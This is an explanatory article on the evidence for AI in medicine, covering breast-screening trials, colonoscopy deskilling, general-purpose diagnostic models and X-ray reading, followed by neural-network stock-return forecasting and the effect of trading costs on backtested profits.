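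## Do patients and doctors do better with it?

Only about six in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer turn out to have it, which makes false alarms common. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram so that fewer cancers are missed, but breast radiologists are scarce. Software that reads mammograms well could help catch more cancers and ease the shortage. But a good score on stored images doesn't show that women benefit. Radiologists may ignore the software's advice, or the software may find cancers that would never have caused harm. The best way to find out is to assign women at random to screening with or without the software and follow them for years.

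### The Swedish trial

Researchers in Sweden tested AI-supported mammography screening in the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026).

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

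This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Having one radiologist read every mammogram instead of two would reduce it by 50%, so the trial came close to replacing the second radiologist. The risk is that a cancer with a low score gets only one human reading. In the Norwegian data that *Performance across different versions* analyses, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10 with version 1.7 of the program, which MASAI also used, and 6.5% did with the newer version 2.1.

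An early safety check of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The difference could just about have been chance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm, so roughly seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

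Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years if there isn't one. These cancers are typically more aggressive, and the radiologists missed some of them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
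|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What the trial established

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its main purpose was to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was not higher than with double reading by more than 20%, a margin the researchers had set. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

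A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, the figure used in headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, even wrote of "significant decreases". HealthDay (2026) correctly called the rate "noninferior". The 12% is the trial's best estimate, but it comes from 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials. A trial would need over a million women to have a good chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%. The larger reductions in invasive, large and aggressive cancers come from even fewer cases, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

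The increase in sensitivity, however, was statistically significant. But sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. The European panel considers finding them a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help settle this. If the software mainly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer of them in those rounds.

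Still, MASAI is good evidence that a programme using AI can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers. That is enough for a programme that is short of radiologists, even without proof that AI reduces interval cancers. Many Swedish regions have already started using such software, according to Lund University.

Other countries have less reason to be confident. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial tested one program with one type of mammography machine and used moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A change of setting mattered for Google's mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, the system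 had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's largely because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more cancers as missed. When they then ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust the system's threshold.

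### German screening, where radiologists chose

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used AI to read the mammograms with 201,079 for whom neither did. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

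The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back hardly changed. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the increase depends on the adjustment being right.

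Eisemann and colleagues needed to adjust their comparison because the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked useful features such as zooming in on all four images at once. This left more of the cancers in the control group and made AI look less useful than it was. The researchers had not expected this, so they changed their plan of analysis to give the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the tag and by who read them.

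The correction is sensible, and several other methods gave similar results. But it can't account for reasons for using AI that the researchers didn't measure, such as a radiologist being tired. To check for leftover bias, they ran the analysis with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. This showed a difference of only 0.8%, but the range of uncertainty ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias.

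PRAIM therefore shows that ordinary screening centres, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, can use such software without calling back noticeably more women. It also supports MASAI's finding that AI increases detection, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Its evidence that women benefit is weaker. About 60% of the additional cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The study had no results yet on interval cancers.

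### Lung cancers on routine chest X-rays

At the 2026 congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), researchers presented a project in which AI analysed 494,688 chest X-rays taken in routine care at 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, radiologists checked the images that the software flagged and judged that 4,288 cases needed further tests. These tests had confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed cancers in the lungs, and doctors were still investigating another 245 suspicious findings.

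So far, about one in 20 investigations has found a cancer, or one for every 2,400 X-rays. Among the 189 patients whose age was known, 45.5% were under 55 or were 75 or older, outside the age range of the screening programmes. A routine X-ray could be their only chance of having a cancer found early.

Redacción Médica's *La IA detecta 209 tumores de pulmón no diagnosticados previamente* (2026) credits the AI with detecting all 209 cancers. But the project had no control group, so nobody knows how many of them radiologists would have found on the same X-rays without it. It is also unclear whether the diagnoses came early enough to help the patients. Of the cancers whose stage was known, only 44% were found before they had spread to distant organs.

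### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In all three projects a radiologist made the decision, so the results depend on both the software's accuracy and how people respond to it. People can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which means going along with a machine even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, though they affected beginners more.

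The other mistake is to disregard good advice. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

The safety net in PRAIM limits automation bias by showing alerts only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the women would otherwise not have received at that screening. The other 1,156 alerts might include missed cancers as well, or the radiologists may have been right to reject nearly all of them. Finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

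The "normal" tag has the opposite effect. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even be useful here, since the tag discourages radiologists from calling back healthy women. But it could also discourage them from looking closely. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group, though nobody yet knows how many they missed.

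### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who rely on software may get worse at working without it, which would matter whenever it fails or is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Adenomas are the most important growths to find because some turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The six-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the margin of error is wide, from roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points.

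The main objection is that the study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, and the centres did more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were simply less attentive on days without the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite some support for an effect on attention, an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when software was also looking for growths.

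Pedersen and colleagues themselves followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

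AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors no longer have the software.

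However, the Norwegian study isn't strong enough to dismiss the concern. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors may have improved simply through practice, since about a year and a half passed between the first phase and the last, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

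Training with AI could even help. Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found better results among doctors who had learned with the software, but it included only six doctors. A randomised study could settle the question by giving AI to some doctors and not others, then testing both groups without it several times over the following months.

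Even if doctors do lose skill, that loss would have to be weighed against what the software adds while they use it. Randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, particularly tiny ones. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, says it is unclear whether this reduces deaths from bowel cancer. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can add costs and worry without preventing any cancer.

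### Hinton's prediction ten years later

Hinton's outer limit of ten years ended in 2026, and the United States has more radiologists than when he made his prediction. Their number has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses more than 250 AI models and grew from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

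In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been right about the direction, but he now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. His advice to stop training them was clearly wrong, but his forecast about reading images was closer to correct, at least for mammograms, where Google's system was more sensitive than the first radiologist at almost the same specificity.

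There are four common explanations for why radiologists are still in demand:

- **Rising demand.** Americans are older and more of them have health insurance. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.
- **Law and payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software missed a disease.
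- **Other tasks.** Radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some specialities, carry out procedures.
- **Weak tools.** Many programs do one narrow job, such as measuring the volume of a kidney, while a radiologist has to notice anything important in the scan.

Radiologists' pay is good evidence for the first explanation. It rose even as their numbers grew, as one would expect if demand grew faster than supply. If software had been taking over much of the work, hospitals would have had less reason to compete for radiologists, and their pay would probably have stagnated. AI may have added to the demand by making scans cheaper and faster. But demand doesn't explain why hospitals needed people, rather than software, to read the additional scans.

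Other tasks can't be the only thing protecting radiologists' jobs either, because some radiologists do little except read scans. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, told Fortune that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If other tasks were the main protection, jobs like his should have been the first to go. Employment figures for different kinds of radiologists would test this, but the national total combines night readers with doctors who spend their days on procedures. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a repost of a CNN article, cites an official forecast of 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, which has the same limitation.

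Weak tools, the law and payment rules all lead hospitals to keep a radiologist in charge, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. The payment rule applies only in the United States, but MASAI's researchers in Sweden also had at least one radiologist read every mammogram. This suggests that American payment rules are not the only obstacle, although Sweden has its own rules and researchers have good reasons to be careful with patients. American regulators have allowed IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor since 2018, so American law does not forbid all automatic diagnosis.

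Eisemann and colleagues used data from PRAIM to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, 15% fewer women would have been called back, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. If a trial confirmed this, weak tools would no longer be a good reason to have people read every mammogram, and any programme that still did so would be doing it because of law, payment or caution. The result would be little evidence about abdominal CT scans, where there are many more diseases to look for.

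## Can general-purpose models diagnose?

A radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan has to look for well over a hundred possible problems, and a doctor in a clinic has to consider many more. Most medical networks look for one disease or a few. IDx-DR can grade a retina, but it can't help when a patient with diabetes has chest pain. Covering all of medicine this way would take a huge number of networks, and someone would still have to decide which ones to run.

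A general-purpose model takes in the patient's history, test results and images along with a question in ordinary language, and answers in prose. The answer can include several possible diagnoses, a suggested test or a question about a symptom. Nobody has to train the model separately for each disease, because it has learned about most of them from its general training text.

The flexibility of a general-purpose model makes it harder to test than a single-task classifier. The classifier gives a score, so engineers can choose a threshold in advance to get the sensitivity they want. A general-purpose model usually gives only an answer, which may change if the user words the question differently. It can also describe things that are not in the image, as captioning systems do.

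### Case puzzles

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. A doctor or a model reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If a test isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model marks the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the right answer.

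OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases by itself. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who lists likely diagnoses, one who argues against the leading one and one who objects to expensive tests. The most accurate version, which ran several panels based on o3, solved 85.5%. The panel reduced costs more than it improved accuracy. A cheaper version solved 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, whereas the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests.

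The 21 doctors who took the test solved only 19.9% of their cases, but they worked under unusual conditions. All were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The researchers also told them not to use search engines or other online sources, because the answers are on the internet. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the system's 85.5% covers all 304, but the system did about as well on the recent ones. Most of those appeared after the models' training data ended, so the system probably did not succeed by memorising answers.

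A more serious limitation is that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The test therefore did not penalize a system for always suspecting a rare disease, and Nori and colleagues could not measure how often theirs would raise a false alarm. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between model and physicians in a study of emergency-room diagnosis, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

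### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a general-purpose model to check its clinicians' work. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green mark means the model has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

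*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. It prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that the reviewers found such errors in roughly a third of visits without it.

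Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in the result. The reviewers judged care by the written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

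A warning helps only if the clinician acts on it. Clinicians at first disregarded more than 35% of the critical alerts, according to Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, and Penda had to coach its staff and track the alerts they ignored. Two patients died during the study, and following the tool's advice might have prevented both deaths. Clinicians with AI spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, compared with 13.0 for those without it. The extra time may explain some of the improvement, and a crowded clinic may not have that time.

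Penda's clinics then took part in a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits, which WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these clinicians had easier patients. The tool cost four cents per patient.

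The trial did not find a significant difference in treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that didn't go away. Such failures are rare in primary care. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly fourteen times as many as the trial included. The trial is good evidence that a model can improve clinicians' decisions, but it was too small to show whether patients end up healthier.

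### When patients ask for themselves

Unlike clinical officers, most patients don't know which symptoms to write down. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with common conditions, such as gallstones or pneumonia. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites.

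Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

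In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, partly because people left out important details. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

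The second and larger loss was that participants often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily solve this problem, because it would also have to ask about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

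People with some medical training may get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a model chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Both studies used written cases, so the students' training may have helped them decide what to tell the model and which suggestions to accept. But the students also had to diagnose rarer diseases, about which they had more to learn from a model.

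Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may question users more carefully. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. People who are really ill might describe theirs more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

### Reading X-rays

General-purpose models have done less well with medical images. عرب 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5 on wrist fractures, published in *Emergency Radiology* in October 2026. The researchers showed the model 396 X-rays, each in a separate conversation, and asked whether there was a fracture, yes or no. They excluded 26 images because the model's answers were unclear. Among the rest, it missed 83 of 170 fractures and reported fractures in 59 of 200 images that had none.

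GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 51.2% and a specificity of 70.5%. Overall, 61.6% of its answers were correct, while a program that always answered "no" would have got 54%. The result is poor, but it covers only one older model and one way of asking. GPT-5 saw a single frontal view of each wrist and had no information about the patient's symptoms, whereas a doctor would normally have a second view and know the symptoms.

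Specialised software does much better on this kind of fracture. Consultant360 reports that BoneView had a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 98.5% on frontal views, though it was tested on different images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* compared both kinds of system on the same 1,000 X-rays of children's wrists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did worse than a convolutional network trained for the task. But that network had learned from other images in the same collection, an advantage it might lose at another hospital.

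More information may help a general-purpose model. Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues gave one the X-rays and clinical data of 1,136 consecutive patients whom an emergency department had referred to orthopaedics (*Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, 2026). Its sensitivity was 76.9% and its specificity 66.8%. It missed 184 fractures. In most of these the bone had not moved out of place, but about one in six of the patients whose fractures it missed needed surgery.

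Newer models are closer to radiologists, at least in accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The models had to give a confidence rating and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with full confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

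A fully confident answer gains ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, so a model that is always fully confident and right in 60% of cases scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it answered "I don't know" in half the cases it got wrong, it would score 800. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was right more often than any other model, and nearly as often as the radiologists, but lost points through confident mistakes. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a clinic because they give the doctor no reason to look again.

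### Models trained on scans and reports

Hospitals already have written reports on millions of scans, and a model can learn from these without anyone marking the images. RADAR, which Alibaba's research institute and a Chinese university hospital presented in Science in September 2026, learned from 424,911 abdominal CT examinations. Its software first separates each scan into organs and matches each organ with the relevant part of the report. The network turns the image and the text into lists of numbers, and training makes these lists similar when the image and text belong together and different when they don't. This links a sentence about a liver cyst to the appearance of the liver rather than to the whole scan.

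RADAR is general in that it covers 146 findings in 18 organs, but it scores each finding, much as a classifier does. Its developers report an average AUC of 0.913. Il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026) gives 0.776 for the best competing image-and-text model. RADAR's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.895, on scans from eight outside centres, which suggests that it relies little on the peculiarities of particular hospitals.

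The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. It did better than 23 of them on average, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). When the radiologists could see its suggestions, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. In practice, radiologists would also know the patients' symptoms and laboratory results, which might have narrowed the gap between them and RADAR.

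Even with a high average AUC, the system can raise many false alarms because it checks for 146 findings. If its specificity were 95% for each finding, a completely healthy person's scan would produce about seven false alarms on average (146 × 0.05). Even at 99%, there would be one or two. Someone would have to dismiss these alarms or order more tests, so the system might save less time in ordinary use than in a reading experiment. In Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*, the developers call RADAR a research tool and say that it needs prospective studies before hospitals use it for patients.

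Other systems can also draft the report. MedVersa, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model that either answers in words or passes the image to a component that outlines an organ or marks a lesion. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans, can pick which of two scans belongs to a patient with a given diagnosis code about 81% of the time, averaged over 692 codes. But Merlin needed more training before it could write reports, according to Technology Networks' *Automated CT Scan Analysis Could Fast-Track Clinical Assessments*.

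Counting the words a draft report shares with a radiologist's report is as poor a measure of quality as it is for captions. Much of a typical report describes normal organs, so a draft can closely resemble the radiologist's version and still leave out a tumour. Counting missed and invented findings is more useful, as is checking whether radiologists who start from a draft work faster without missing more.

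### Why exam scores are a poor guide

Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, but the person who writes an exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the relevant facts, putting them into medical terms and making sure that there is a right answer. Bean and colleagues gave their three models exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model got more than 80% of these questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer to the corresponding scenario.

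Simulated patients were not much better as a substitute for real users. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Simulated patients and people also had trouble with different scenarios, so a developer who relied on simulations could fix the wrong problems.

A convincing study would enrol patients as they arrive, including the many who have nothing serious, and have the model's intended users operate it. The comparison group should keep its usual aids, which Bean and colleagues' control group had but the doctors in Microsoft's study lacked. Researchers should also assign people at random and follow the patients afterwards instead of only grading the notes, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

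Such studies take time, and models change quickly. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Few organisations could afford a trial of 139,000 people for every new version. Testing how ordinary people use a model is much cheaper. Bean and colleagues collected their 2,400 responses in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total. A company that offers medical advice to millions of people could easily repeat that test before each release.

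## Can deep learning predict prices well enough to make money?

Knight's other example in 2017 was trading. Trading models are in one way easier to check than medical ones, because tomorrow's price shows whether today's forecast was right. But a price moves once enough people act on a forecast, whereas a tumour doesn't change when a network recognises it. If traders could tell that a share selling for $100 today would sell for $110 tomorrow, they would buy it until it cost nearly $110, leaving little further rise to predict.

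### Why markets are harder than speech or pictures

This competition removes most of the signal from past prices. Careful transcribers get about 95% of the words in a telephone call right, so the recording must contain the information a network needs. But a share's return over the next month depends mostly on news that nobody has yet, which no network can extract from old data.

Independent observations are also scarce. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, but sixty years of stock market history contain only 720 months. Thousands of shares have a return in each of those months, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so a network learns much less from a crash that halves 5,000 prices than from 5,000 separate events.

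Market patterns also change. English sounds much as it did thirty years ago, but interest rates, regulations and the mix of investors keep shifting. Investors cause some of the change by trading on patterns they find. In 2016 McLean and Pontiff re-examined 97 patterns that researchers had reported in share returns. They found that profits were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck. The larger drop is what we would expect if investors read the research and competed for the same profits.

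### A forecast slightly better than none

The best-known test of neural networks on share returns is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), which used data on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. Each month, the networks predicted each share's return over the next month from more than 900 numbers, such as the company's size, recent returns and industry. The test covered the last thirty years of the data, and the networks learned only from earlier data.

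The score was a version of R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns)

Always forecasting a return of zero scores 0%. The best network scored 0.40%, while an ordinary linear regression with the same inputs scored about −3.5% because it had fitted noise in the training data. The best network had three hidden layers, and adding a fourth or fifth didn't help, whereas in speech recognition seven layers did much better than one.

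Yet these forecasts did impressively in a backtest, which is a trial of a trading rule on past prices. Each month, the rule bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.35 when it took larger positions in larger companies and 2.45 when all positions were the same size. Holding the S&P 500 over those thirty years had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5.

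### Many small bets

An R² of 0.4% can be worth so much because the strategy makes many bets at once. This R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004) between forecasts and returns.

Suppose a trader makes even-money bets of $1 with that much skill, which means winning 53% of them. The average gain is 0.53 − 0.47, or 6 cents per bet, while the result of a single bet typically varies by about $1. Over 100 independent bets, the expected gain grows a hundredfold, to $6. The variability grows only tenfold, to $10, because wins and losses partly cancel out. The ratio of gain to variability has therefore risen from 0.06 to 0.6. In general:

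ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets)

Investors call this the fundamental law of active management. Over a year, a skill of 0.06 gives the following Sharpe ratios:

| Bets | Independent bets a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One market index, once a month | 12 | 0.2 |
| 100 independent bets a month | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| 4,700 shares a month, if they were all independent | 56,400 | 14 |

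A stock market can easily contain 4,700 shares, but nobody gets a Sharpe ratio near 14 from monthly forecasts of their returns. By the same formula, ratios of 1.35 and 2.45 correspond to roughly 40 and 140 independent bets a month. The formula is only approximate, but it shows how far the number of independent bets falls below the number of shares because shares move together, and why ranking many shares against each other is so much more rewarding than predicting the whole market.

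### What trading costs leave

Backtests like these usually ignore the cost of trading. Take the strategy with 1,200 independent bets, and suppose that its returns vary by 10% a year. A Sharpe ratio of 2.1 then means an average return of about 21% above the risk-free rate. If the strategy trades shares worth twice its capital each month, it trades 24 times its capital in a year:

| Cost per dollar traded | Cost per year | Return after costs | Sharpe ratio |
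|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 20.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 18.4% | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 12% | 8.8% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 24% | −3.2% | −0.3 |

Shares in large companies are cheap to trade, while those in tiny companies can be very expensive, especially for a fund that wants to buy a lot of them. It therefore matters a great deal which shares the profits come from.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) that deep learning made much of its profit on shares that are hard to trade and when markets were volatile. According to CUHK Business School, the profit was 62% lower without the smallest companies, 68% lower without companies that had no credit rating and 80% lower without companies in financial distress around a rating downgrade. Trading costs reduced the profit further, because the strategies changed their holdings often and took extreme positions.

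This makes economic sense because mistakes in prices last longest where correcting them is expensive, so most of the mistakes a network finds will be there. Even if the forecasts are accurate, an investor can't profit fully from them.

However, the signals in the study were still profitable in recent years, and also when an investor used them only to choose shares to buy. The second result is encouraging because selling small companies' shares short can be costly or even impossible.

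### Can a model learn 12,000 weights from twelve months?

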